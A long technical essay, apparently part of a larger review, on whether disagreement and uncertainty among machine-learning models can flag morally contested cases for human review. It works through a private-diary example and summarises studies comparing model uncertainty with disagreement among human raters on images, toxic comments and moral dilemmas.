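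Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. Like a disagreement flag, the method responds to whatever the training cases left open, including both the shopping list and the diary. They suggest asking the designer follow-up questions to resolve this.

The method also requires at least one candidate reward function to be close to the true one, and the researchers considered only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any family of reward functions for which the system can calculate approximate probabilities. But a larger family helps only if it includes the consideration that matters. Adding more rules about consent and harm, for example, would still leave the promise unrepresented.

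### When irrelevant details change the verdict

A case may also be unfamiliar to a moral classifier because of how it is described. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues added 60 short texts and pictures to moral questions. The texts described things irrelevant to the questions, such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell.

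In dilemmas where either choice breaks a moral rule, the added texts moved the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The shifts were usually smaller in clear cases, but for one small Llama model, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the clearly better action by about 30 points on average. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the shifts.

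Three of the four models that read the texts were small. The judgments of the largest, GPT-4.1, generally shifted less, so today's strongest models may be more stable. Developers who build ensembles from small models to save money should still check for such shifts, because models that react differently to a foul smell could disagree about a case that nobody finds hard.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how much of this instability is ordinary noise. The study gave four models 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users judge who was in the wrong. Small edits, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about the rate expected from asking again, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of unchanged dilemmas. Retelling the story from another point of view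 changed 24.3% of verdicts.

Verdicts changed most often in dilemmas where a model's answers already varied from one run to the next. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe these dilemmas as morally ambiguous. But the correlation links two kinds of instability in the models, so it doesn't establish that people would also find them difficult.

The language of a moral question can affect a model's verdict even more than the wording does. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, translated moral questions into several languages and gave them to 13 openly available models, whose verdicts varied considerably with the language. They also used a dataset of judgments collected separately from speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

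If the models had adopted the moral views of each language's speakers, they should have matched speakers of every language about equally well. Farid and colleagues also checked that their translations largely preserved the original meaning, so translation errors are unlikely to be the main cause of the differences. More plausibly, the models learned to make these judgments mostly from English. An ensemble might therefore flag the same request more often in Hindi than in English, but that would not show that the request is morally harder for Hindi speakers.

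### Four tests, with the diary as an example

A developer can test why a case was flagged. Suppose five models give a 95% probability that publishing the diary is wrong, and five others give 5%.

To add labelled cases like the flagged diary, the developer collects 60 harmless disclosures made without consent, such as a dead person's letters, school reports and travel notes. Ten people judge each case. The developer then retrains all ten models on the full distribution of their answers, leaving out the diary itself.

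| The models' answers on the diary after retraining | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| All near 5%, or all near 95% | The diary was unfamiliar, and people mostly agree about similar cases |
| All near 50% | The diary was unfamiliar, and people are divided over similar cases |
| Still split | The new cases don't settle what the models disagree about, or training is unstable |

Disagreement should disappear in both of the first two results, so the developer has to look at the models' probabilities. With majority labels, the models could become confident about both settled and contested cases, and the test would no longer distinguish them. In the Dirty-MNIST experiments, mutual information fell from 0.048 to 0.029 as the share of the training data used rose from 1% to 10%, while a single network's average entropy did not fall steadily.

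The choice of similar cases also affects the result. If all 60 were shopping lists, the models would probably learn to permit every harmless disclosure, including the diary. They would then agree about the diary because the developer had ignored whatever makes it different, such as the author's expectation of privacy. Someone should ask raters about the diary too and check whether the retrained models predict their answers.

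To test whether a split comes from the wording, the developer writes 20 versions of the diary case that change the names, towns and sentence order but keep the moral facts, and asks each model about all of them. The developer also asks each model the original question 20 times to measure how much its answers vary by chance. If verdicts change much more across the versions than across the repeats, the models are reacting to the wording, and the split is weak evidence about the moral question. If each model keeps its own verdict across the versions, the models have probably learned different rules. But a stable split doesn't show that a case is contested, because the shopping list could produce an equally stable one.

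The developer changes one moral fact at a time and keeps the rest of the wording. First, the developer replaces "she had not agreed to this" with "she had agreed to this". The five models that called publication wrong now call it permissible, and the other five don't change their answers. Next, the developer restores the original sentence and replaces "nobody was hurt" with "her sister was humiliated". Now the five models that had called publication permissible call it wrong. So one group's answers depend on consent and the other's on harm, and the reviewer can consider the specific question of whether it is wrong to disclose something private without consent if nobody is harmed.

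This is probably the most useful test for the reviewer, because it identifies what the models disagree about. If neither change affected any verdict, the developer would have to look for another cause, such as the word "diary" itself. The test doesn't show whether people find the question hard, and it can detect only the considerations the developer thinks to vary.

**Compare cases at the same distance from the training data.** The other tests examine one case, while this one examines the flag as a whole. The developer gathers perhaps 1,000 cases that several people have judged, and measures how far each is from the training data. Suppose 34% of the flagged cases turn out to be contested, compared with 17% of the others. That looks like good evidence for the flag, but it could arise like this:

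| | Flagged cases | Contested among flagged | Unflagged cases | Contested among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | 60 | 6 (10%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| Far from the training data | 240 | 96 (40%) | 160 | 64 (40%) |
| All cases | 300 | 102 (34%) | 700 | 118 (17%) |

At each distance, flagged cases are no more likely to be contested than unflagged ones. The flag only seemed to work because flagged cases were more often unfamiliar, and unfamiliar cases in this example are more often contested. If flagged cases were contested more often even at the same distance, disagreement among models would help identify contested cases beyond what distance alone can show. A regression that predicts how divided raters are from both distance and model disagreement makes the same comparison without sorting cases into groups.

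Controlling for distance can also hide a real effect. When developers discard scenarios that divide their raters, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, contested cases become unfamiliar because they are contested. Researchers may then credit distance with finding cases that disagreement would have found. The distance measure can also be wrong, as it is for the two diaries whose descriptions differ only in a promise. Repeating the comparison with models trained on data that include contested cases would help.

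### Is an easy case worth a reviewer's time?

A defender of the flag can reply that an unfamiliar case deserves a human decision even if it turns out to be easy. The flag alone doesn't show whether the case is a shopping list or something that would do serious harm. If the system's verdict depends on the random seed, it has no good basis for deciding alone. People can often settle such cases quickly. De Jong and colleagues give the example of a clearly visible object that was missing from a classifier's training data but that a person may recognise at once.

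The reply is persuasive when mistakes are serious. In the earlier example, asking a person had the lowest expected loss if between 10% and 50% of such acts were wrong. If only 2% of unfamiliar disclosures are wrong, permitting one has an expected loss of 0.2, compared with 1 for asking. But nobody knows the percentage for a new kind of case until people have reviewed some.

A developer doesn't have to keep reviewing the same kind of false alarm. If reviewers examine 29 randomly chosen cases of one kind and find none of them wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of that kind are wrong. At these costs, the system can then permit the rest. False alarms are therefore acceptable as a way to learn about kinds of case that come up often. Sampling helps less if almost every flagged case is of a new kind, or if the system groups together cases as different as shopping lists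 and diaries.

False alarms cause other problems. Reviewers who see a long run of shopping lists may start to approve cases without reading them, much as the programmers in Soares's example lost interest. People who write in Hindi, or in an unusual style, might have to wait for a reviewer more often than others who make the same request.

On this reply, the flag is a way to find unfamiliar cases, and a developer who wants to find them should also measure familiarity directly. A good distance measure could catch a new kind of case even when every model gives the same verdict. Existing measures are unreliable, so it seems best to use both disagreement and distance, and to tell the reviewer which one triggered the flag. A reviewer who is told "the system has seen few cases like this" can take a quick look and perhaps add a new label, whereas "people disagreed about similar cases" may call for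 a second reviewer. The flag would still miss the lie that divides raters 60 to 40, because the models have seen many such lies and don't disagree about them.

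## Checking the flag against disagreement among human raters

If models tended to disagree where people do, their disagreement would be a good flag for contested cases. Researchers can test this by taking items that several people have labelled and comparing the raters' disagreement about each item with the models' disagreement or doubt. The clearest tests so far use photographs, faces and abusive comments. The tests on comments are more relevant to the diary than those on photographs, because whether to remove a comment is at least partly a moral question and whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog is not.

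### Eight models and 51 raters

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight image classifiers from three families and compared the classifiers' answers with people's. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by about 51 people. The other, FER+, has photographs of faces, each with up to ten labels such as "happiness", "fear" or "neutral".

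| | Raters unanimous | Raters divided |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H: pictures on which all eight models agreed | 93% | 78% |
| FER+: faces on which all eight models agreed | 81% | 46% |

The human raters were divided on 85% of the CIFAR-10H pictures that the models disagreed about, compared with 60% of those the models agreed about. Disagreement among the models therefore gave some indication of disagreement among people, but a flag that relied on it would have missed 78% of the pictures and 46% of the faces that divided people. The models had unanimously chosen the correct label for nearly all the missed CIFAR-10H pictures.

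The 78% makes the flag look worse than it is, because unanimity among 51 people is a much stricter standard than unanimity among eight models. If every picture were clear and each rater clicked the wrong label 2% of the time, at least one of the 51 raters would dissent on 64% of the pictures, the same share that divided the real raters. A group of eight with the same error rate would be divided on only 15%.

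Careless mistakes can't explain all the disagreement, since people mostly confused similar animals, such as cats with dogs and deer with horses. Still, the average disagreement on CIFAR-10H was only about as high as it would be if two of 51 raters dissented, and most of the pictures that raters disagreed on had less. Few people would call a case contested because one or two people in 51 objected to the usual verdict.

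Correlations are fairer because they account for how much the raters disagreed. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that models and raters rank the items identically, the vote entropy of the eight models correlated with rater disagreement at 0.32 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 on FER+. The models' average entropy did better, at 0.36 and 0.57. The best single model's entropy reached 0.35 and 0.55, so a developer who had trained only that model would have done almost as well.

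Singh and Pakrashi conclude that developers shouldn't trust model uncertainty by default to find ambiguous items. That seems right, though the results for faces are more encouraging than their emphasis on unanimity suggests. People disagree much more about facial expressions than about animals, and in that respect faces are the better comparison for moral cases.

### Five moderators and their reasons

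Counting votes ignores why the models disagree. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to use the models' written reasons as well. They gave one language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, five roles as a content moderator, which emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. In each role, the model read a comment, wrote its reasons and decided whether to keep or remove the comment.

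A second program turned each set of reasons into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. Wawer and Chudziak averaged the similarity of these lists over all ten pairs of roles and sorted 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset into four states. They counted the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five matched.

| State | Verdicts | Reasons | Comments | Average rater disagreement, from 0 to 1 |
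|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | agree | similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Divergent agreement | agree | different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Convergent disagreement | split 3 to 2 | similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| Divergent disagreement | split 3 to 2 | different | 635 | 0.73 |

In this test, a comment counted as contested if it was in the quarter with the most rater disagreement. Each signal's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen contested comment higher than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The structural signal, which combines verdicts and reasons, reached 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy alone and 0.68 for dissimilarity of reasons alone. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known rater disagreement reached 0.73, so the structural signal did about as well without needing those labels.

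Most of the difference between states came from the verdicts. Raters disagreed much more about comments that split the roles than about comments that didn't, and average disagreement rose only from 0.73 to 0.81 when the reasons were also similar. The reasons were more useful for deciding what to review first. The roles split 3 to 2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments, which is far too many for a practical flag, and flagging only convergent disagreement reduces this to 127. But about 250 comments counted as contested, so a reviewer who saw only those 127 would have missed at least half of the contested comments.

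Wawer and Chudziak suggest that when roles give similar reasons but different verdicts, they may understand the comment in the same way but weigh the values differently. That is a natural reading, and it would fit the diary case, where five roles might all mention that the author never consented and that nobody was harmed, yet disagree about whether to publish.

However, each role had instructions on what to emphasise, so a split may only show that the roles followed them. For example, a role told to protect privacy might object to posting a stranger's shopping list. The similarity score compares the wording of the reasons, but two texts can discuss the same things and make opposite claims about them. The reasons a language model writes may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

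Missing context can produce the same pattern. In one example, a commenter complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The harm and community roles recommended removing the comment, while the free-expression and legal roles recommended keeping it. The split may have reflected a conflict between protection and free speech. But the comment didn't make clear who "these people" were, and the rest of the conversation might have settled the matter. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method can't distinguish these explanations.

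When all five copies got the same prompt instead of different roles, the structural signal was no better than dissimilarity alone. With roles, its advantage also held for two other base models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3, so it doesn't depend on one company's model. But all the comments were in English and came from one public dataset, which the models may have seen in training. Wawer and Chudziak also did not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

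### Contested comments and costly ones

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) examined a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The main test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. The quarter of comments whose raters were most evenly divided again counted as contested.

The model's confidence was slightly worse than guessing at identifying contested comments, with an AUROC of 0.46. Its probabilities for these comments were not close to 50%, as they should have been if it were least confident where people disagree. It often gave a sarcastic comment a high probability of being toxic when the raters were split. On an ordinary sample of comments, when the model gave a 97% probability of toxicity, an average of only 49% of raters agreed.

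Yadav then used six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity. The average entropy of the six answers had an AUROC of 0.75. Yadav calls this measure "decomposition-spread", but it measures how uncertain the answers are on average, not how far apart they are. In the terms used for ensembles, it is closer to shared doubt than to disagreement. Six answers of 50% would give the highest possible score, while three confident yeses and three confident noes would give almost zero.

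The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Three other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, gave an AUROC of only 0.52. Every possible set of three from the original six did better, so the low score wasn't due to the number of questions. The original six also fell to 0.52 on 7,599 comments from the hate-speech dataset that Wawer and Chudziak used. Yadav explains this drop by saying that the six questions covered what people disagree about when they judge toxicity, but not when they judge hate speech.

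A moral classifier could similarly answer separate questions about consent, harm and promises. In the diary case, though, it might answer them all confidently, since there was clearly no consent and no harm. People who disagree about the diary may accept both facts but disagree about whether a lack of consent is enough to make publication wrong, which none of the separate questions covers.

The signal that was better at finding contested comments also did not help reduce costs. Yadav assumed that leaving up a toxic comment cost 5, removing a harmless one cost 1 and asking a person cost 0.5. The probability that a comment was toxic was taken to be the share of raters who called it toxic. When raters are evenly divided, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as asking, so asking saves nothing. When one in six raters calls it toxic, leaving it up and removing it each have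 an expected cost of about 0.83, so asking saves 0.33. Under these costs, the comments most worth reviewing were therefore those that most raters considered harmless.

Choosing comments for human review by the six-question score gave an overall loss of 0.542, where lower is better, compared with 0.546 for choosing at random. Using the model's own confidence gave 0.504, but this was partly luck. The model overestimated toxicity so badly that only about 24% of the comments it rated 50% likely to be toxic actually were, which happened to be close to the one-in-six probability at which review reduces loss most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, reviewing the comments closest to 50% was worse than choosing at random. Cases where review reduces loss most and contested cases may therefore need different scores as well as different thresholds.

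The six questions didn't help specialised toxicity classifiers either. On the 435 comments that all the models had scored, the AUROC of Google's Perspective classifier fell from 0.75 with its own confidence to 0.68 with the questions. Three versions of such classifiers all did worse with the questions, probably because their confidence already tracked rater disagreement fairly well. Two of the three were trained on comments from the same dataset.

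Yadav also suggests that the strongest language models don't need the questions, but reports no test of this. The one large general-purpose language model in the comparison, gpt-oss-120b, gained more than any other model, rising from 0.58 to 0.66. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the questions help models whose own confidence is a poor guide to how much people disagree.

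### Models that imitate individual raters

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) took a more direct approach by training models to imitate particular people. They used 27,665 social media posts that a pool of 18 raters had labelled as hateful or not. Most posts had labels from at least three raters. They built one ensemble in which each model learned from a single rater's labels. They also built two versions that needed less computation, in which one network processed the text and then predicted each rater's answer separately.

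For a new post, each version predicts what all 18 raters would say, and the variance of those predictions measures the expected disagreement. This differs from disagreement among models with different seeds. If a version predicts that nine raters would call a post hateful and nine wouldn't, that split is a forecast of how people will divide.

On these posts, all three versions tracked rater disagreement better than dropout or a single model's confidence did. The two cheaper versions reached a correlation of about 0.47. They also did well on six emotions in Reddit comments, except that in the full data for joy, the per-rater method had no advantage over the usual measures.

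A network with a separate final layer to imitate each rater took 22 minutes to train, compared with 21 for an ordinary model and 158 for training a separate model for each rater. Davani and colleagues also trained a single model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and its correlation with actual disagreement was also about 0.47. A developer who already has several ratings per case and wants only a flag could start with that model. Predictions for individual raters are more useful if the reviewer also wants to know who would object.

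A correlation of 0.47 is better than it may sound, because three raters give a poor measure of how contested a post is. Suppose half the posts in a dataset would divide the public 60 to 40 and the other half 95 to 5. Three randomly chosen raters would agree unanimously on 28% of the contested posts, and at least one would dissent on 14% of the clear ones. A flag that perfectly separated the contested posts from the clear ones would then have a correlation of only about 0.58 with disagreement among those three raters. If each item has enough raters, researchers can estimate this maximum for their own data by checking how well disagreement among half of the raters predicts disagreement among the other half.

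In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) repeated the approach with posts that three raters had each labeled hateful, offensive or normal. They compared a model trained on majority labels, one trained on how the raters' votes split, and one with a separate final layer for each of 106 raters. When the models mislabeled posts on which raters split only between "hateful" and "offensive", average confidence was 71% for the majority-trained model and 50% for the per-rater model.

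A flag needs the model to be less confident on such posts. But Muhumuza and colleagues report this comparison only for wrong answers, so it doesn't show how well confidence would separate disputed posts from settled ones. They also fault the per-rater model for matching the majority label on only 54.5% of disputed posts, compared with 57.9% for the majority-trained model. But the majority label on a disputed post usually means that two people outvoted one, and failing to predict it is a minor flaw in a system that would pass the post to a person anyway.

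How well a model can imitate a rater depends partly on how many labels the rater has given. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) compared ensembles with one member per rater against ensembles that learned from a randomly chosen rater's label for each text. By one measure of distance from the raters' split, one member per rater worked better on two datasets, one with six raters and the other with eight. It worked worse on a dataset with 670 raters, most of whom had labelled little, and on one with only three. Davani and colleagues had a similar problem with emotion labels, because some raters had no positive examples for their part of the model to learn from.

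Cui and colleagues also choose how much weight each member gets, and can reward or penalise differences between members during this step. They use whichever setting does better on a separate set of texts. Their averages matched the raters' split more closely than earlier methods did on all four datasets, by a standard measure of prediction error. They don't report whether members disagreed more about the texts that divided raters. A close match doesn't guarantee that, since the members may all predict the same split.

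### Doubt tracks raters better than disagreement does

Several tests measured both how much predictions differed from one another and how uncertain each prediction was. Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, trained an emotion classifier on the FER+ faces with the full distribution of raters' answers, then used dropout to get varying predictions for each face. Average entropy, their measure of aleatoric uncertainty, correlated with rater disagreement at 0.30. Mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, correlated with it at −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

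The faces with the highest mutual information included dark-skinned people, a face turned away from the camera and a brightly lit photograph. The raters nearly agreed about some of these faces. The network had first learned from photographs of celebrities, most of them white, so its disagreement seems to have picked out faces unlike its training data, as one would expect from the shopping list example. A flag based on this disagreement would have sent some people's photographs for review more often than others' without finding the expressions that people read differently.

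In *Hesitation is defeat?*, Manzo and Ive (2025) compared dropout with a deep ensemble on the task of predicting whether a written chest X-ray report described fluid in the lungs. They did not have labels from multiple doctors, so they used two rule-based programs as substitutes. The programs mark a report as positive, negative or uncertain, mostly by looking for phrases such as "cannot be ruled out".

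Every report used for training had to be labelled positive or negative. When Manzo and Ive labelled the uncertain reports at random, the ensemble's total entropy had a correlation of 0.85 with whether the main labelling program had marked a report as uncertain. When they labelled all the uncertain reports positive, the correlation fell to 0.02, although accuracy rose from about 88% to 98%. With random labels, the models had learned that reports with hedged wording could be either positive or negative, but with the uniform label they learned to classify such reports confidently as positive.

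Cleaning moral labels is therefore risky, because it can improve the test score while removing the signal that a flag needs. But the experiment involved no human disagreement. The programs react to particular words, and they counted some reports as uncertain because the heart's size was described as "borderline", even though those reports clearly ruled out fluid in the lungs.

| Test | Training labels | Correlation of disagreement with rater or labeller uncertainty | Correlation of entropy with the same |
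|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pakrashi, animals and vehicles | one label per picture | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Singh and Pakrashi, faces | majority | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, faces | full split | −0.03 | 0.30 |
| Manzo and Ive, ensemble | uncertain reports labelled at random | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Manzo and Ive, ensemble | uncertain reports all positive | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The researchers used different kinds of correlation, so numbers are safer to compare within a row than between rows. In every row, entropy tracked uncertainty among raters or labelling programs at least slightly better than model disagreement did. To find contested cases, a developer should therefore look first at the models' uncertainty, and use their disagreement mainly to find unfamiliar cases.

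Disagreement among models tracked disagreement among people rating faces in Singh and Pakrashi's test, but not in the dropout test. The training labels could explain this, since models trained on the full split of raters' answers tend to share the same doubt, while models trained only on the majority answer can disagree with each other. The tests also differed in other ways. One compared eight separately trained models, and the other compared variants of a single network.

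With the sampling method that Inoshita and Ueno tested, entropy correlated less strongly with rater disagreement after training on the full split of rater labels (0.49) than after training on majority labels (0.56). Both correlations are across 23 emotions rather than individual comments, so they are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.84 for majority labels. Close cases with similar wording can have different majority labels, so a model trained only on majority labels may still learn some doubt about them.

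Larger language models have benefited more clearly. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about eight billion weights each to label a text, explain the label and state a confidence. They rewarded the models for matching the share of raters who had chosen each label. After ordinary training on majority labels, the probabilities stated by one model, Qwen-3, were off by an average of 20 to 25 percentage points, depending on the task. The new method reduced this error to about 15 or 16 points and slightly improved accuracy.

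Giving the models a couple of worked examples in the prompt mostly improved their accuracy but not their match with the raters, so choosing the right label and predicting how many people would choose it seem to be partly separate skills. The match also transferred poorly from one task to another. When Lu and colleagues tested a Qwen-3 model trained on emotions on sarcasm, it was off by 30 points, twice the error of one trained on sarcasm. A developer who wants a model to predict where people disagree about privacy should probably collect several ratings of each privacy case rather than rely on ratings of insults.

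Developers can also choose the wrong model if they score models against majority labels, because such a score favours confident answers even where raters are divided. Inoshita and Ueno's sampling method came closest to the raters' split but looked badly calibrated when they scored it this way.

### What disagreement among raters leaves out

All these tests measure the flag against disagreement among raters, which is an imperfect standard. Contested cases divide informed people, but raters may be uninformed or may not have read the case carefully. Even raters who read carefully may disagree about what a label means rather than about what someone should do.

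The simplest problem is that raters may disagree because some were careless. Muhumuza and colleagues looked for this by comparing the words that raters had highlighted to support their labels. Dissenters who had misread a post should have highlighted different words from everybody else. Yet for 73% of the pairs who disagreed over whether a post was "hateful" or "offensive", the words both raters highlighted made up at least 30% of all the words either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. On average, the highlights of raters who disagreed overlapped about as much as those of raters who agreed.

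That is good evidence that many raters noticed the same things but applied different standards. It doesn't rule out carelessness, since a hurried rater might also highlight the most obvious insult and then click the wrong label. With only three raters, one mistake is enough to make a post look disputed, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a mistake from a different standard in any single case.

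Unclear instructions can make raters disagree even if they share the same values. For 43% of the disputed test posts in the same data, raters disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Two people might agree that a post is vile and that a website should remove it, but still choose different labels because nobody told them where "offensive" ends. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest using a graduated scale of harm instead. If disagreement drops after such a change, some of it was probably about the labels. The person who wrote the instructions may be able to resolve such a case, but a reviewer can't do so by thinking harder about morality.

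Disagreement caused by missing context needs a different remedy. Raters of the comment about "these people" might have agreed if they had seen the conversation. Some raters of the diary may assume its author was a private person who would have hated the idea, while others assume the author hoped for readers. Each group could accept the other's verdict if the other's assumption were true. Asking raters what further fact would change their answer would reveal this kind of disagreement, and the flagged case should then go to someone who can find out that fact.

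Ratings can also fail to record doubt. If ten people find a case very hard but all choose "permissible", the data show perfect agreement. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* describes a simple way to fix this problem for pictures of handwritten digits.

Raters in that 2026 assessment could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, so the share of "unsure" answers measures individual doubt separately from disagreement between raters. If raters of moral cases had the same option, the reviewer could tell whether ten people were all unsure about the diary or firmly divided five to five, and could treat the two results differently.

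Agreement may also depend on who the raters were. Davani and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues of gang-related posts, in which experts from the communities involved drew on their own experience and labelled the posts differently from graduate students. If only students had labelled the posts, they might have seemed clear. Flagging them for review would then have counted as a false alarm, even though better-informed people disagree about them.

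These faults can make a flag look worse or better than it is. Raters' random mistakes lower the correlation of even a perfect flag, but a model can also score well by learning which wording confuses raters, even when the confusion has nothing to do with morality. To find out which happened, a developer could take perhaps 100 cases on which the flag and the raters disagree, give new raters the missing facts and clearer instructions, and let them discuss each case before they answer. If the new raters still divide over a case that the flag missed, the flag failed on a contested case, but if they agree, the original ratings were at fault.

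## Whether language models hesitate where people divide over moral dilemmas

The diary is more like a classic moral dilemma than like a photograph or an abusive comment. Researchers have put many such dilemmas to general-purpose language models. A developer can use these models to flag contested cases only if they hesitate, or disagree with one another, over the dilemmas that divide people.

### Clear and ambiguous scenarios

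*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 language models with MoralChoice, a set of scenarios that each offer two actions. In the 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better, as when the choice is between stopping for a pedestrian and hitting them. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, there is a reason against each action. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

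They asked each question in six forms, using three phrasings with the two actions in either order, and sampled several answers to each. A model's total entropy then splits into the average entropy within a form and the disagreement between forms, much as an ensemble's splits into entropy within models and disagreement between them. A model that always picks whichever action comes first would look undecided overall, but all of its entropy would come from disagreement between forms.

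Most models strongly favoured the better action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones, with exceptions in both sets. Some of the smallest models were uncertain even about clear scenarios. In some clear scenarios about sports and games, at least seven of the 28 models strongly favoured cheating, for example by faking a foul in basketball. A panel that included those models could have flagged a case that people find easy.

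In the ambiguous scenarios, seven models usually had a clear preference. Their average entropy was about 0.7 bits, equivalent to choosing one action roughly 80% of the time. Six of the seven were commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave the commercial models leanings that carried over to ambiguous cases.

Several commercial models also leaned the same way. Among GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2, every pair had a correlation of at least 0.75 across the ambiguous scenarios. All four strongly preferred refusing to help the mother die, so a panel of these models would not have shown that people disagree about assisted suicide. None of the four had a correlation above 0.28 with the open models in the same comparison, so a mixed panel would have disagreed more often.

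The survey doesn't show that models hesitate more as people become more divided. Three annotators checked each clear scenario, but the researchers chose the ambiguous ones themselves, writing 100 and reviewing others that a language model had generated. They didn't ask people to vote on the ambiguous scenarios, so we can't tell which ones divide people evenly.

### Newer models are more decisive

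Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models. Nineteen of them usually chose the action that kept the moral rule at stake. Newer releases from most companies tended to be firmer than older ones, often choosing to break the rule less than a quarter of the time. The hesitation that Scherrer and colleagues saw on these scenarios in 2023 has therefore partly disappeared.

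Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. They put the answers to each scenario into one of three groups: most people would keep the rule, most would break it, or between 40% and 60% would break it. GPT-4o-mini's answers fell into the same group as people's on 65% of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did on 50%. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 scenarios.

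They then added details that tend to make people more willing to break a rule. Making the benefits explicit, describing the suffering vividly or replacing a stranger with a relative typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. A model that broke the rule 10% of the time before the change would therefore still keep it at least 75% of the time afterward. Involving a relative had the largest effect on people, while most models responded most to explicit benefits. A detail that makes an easy case hard for people may therefore leave a model nearly as decisive as before.

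### Where people divide

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* includes human votes, which MoralChoice lacks. Its 1,618 dilemmas come from the Reddit forum where users judge who was in the wrong, and each has about 32 verdicts on average. To stop models from recalling the original posts, the researchers had a language model retell them and kept only the retellings it no longer identified as coming from the forum. They asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as it had human verdicts, then compared the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of human verdicts that did.

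The models' verdicts were close to people's on dilemmas where people nearly agreed, and the gap grew as people became more divided. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the GPT models missed the human share by about 34 percentage points, and a panel of all the models by about 30. Even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

A program that always answered "50% acceptable" would have been off by at most 10 percentage points on the most divided fifth of the dilemmas. Its average error over the whole dataset would have been about 25 points, because the dataset has about the same number of dilemmas at each level of agreement. The GPT models' average error was also 25 points, and the panel's was 22.

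Such a program would be useless as a flag because it treats every dilemma alike. A model can therefore come fairly close to the human split without recognising which cases are contested. A model could also rank the cases correctly while being far from the human split, for example if it were 99% sure about easy cases and 90% sure about contested ones. The researchers didn't report how well the models' confidence ranked the dilemmas from easy to contested.

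The researchers found a way to bring the models' answers closer to people's. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 82% of those the models cited in their reasons, while people's ten most common values made up only 35% of theirs. The researchers therefore sampled sets of values from what people had written about each topic and told the models to judge by them. The average gap between the models' answers and people's fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas that divided people most.

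If the models had hedged on every dilemma, the average gap would have been 25 points, so they must have followed differences between dilemmas. But the values came from comments on the same dilemmas that the researchers used for testing, so the method still needs a test on new ones. It may also need separate data for each culture, because *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models understate how much cultures disagree, especially about sexuality and the family.

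### An option to toss a coin

Hesitation is easier to observe when respondents can decline to choose. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, described pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney but differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. When people had to choose a patient, 17% of their answers went against the majority. Models departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6% of answers.

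The researchers then added the option of tossing a coin. People used it for all kinds of pairs, but models rarely did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that used it most, did so much less than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. A coin toss is an imperfect measure of moral difficulty. On Chang's account it suits options that are equally good, and someone who thinks two patients are on a par rather than equal might refuse to leave the choice to chance.

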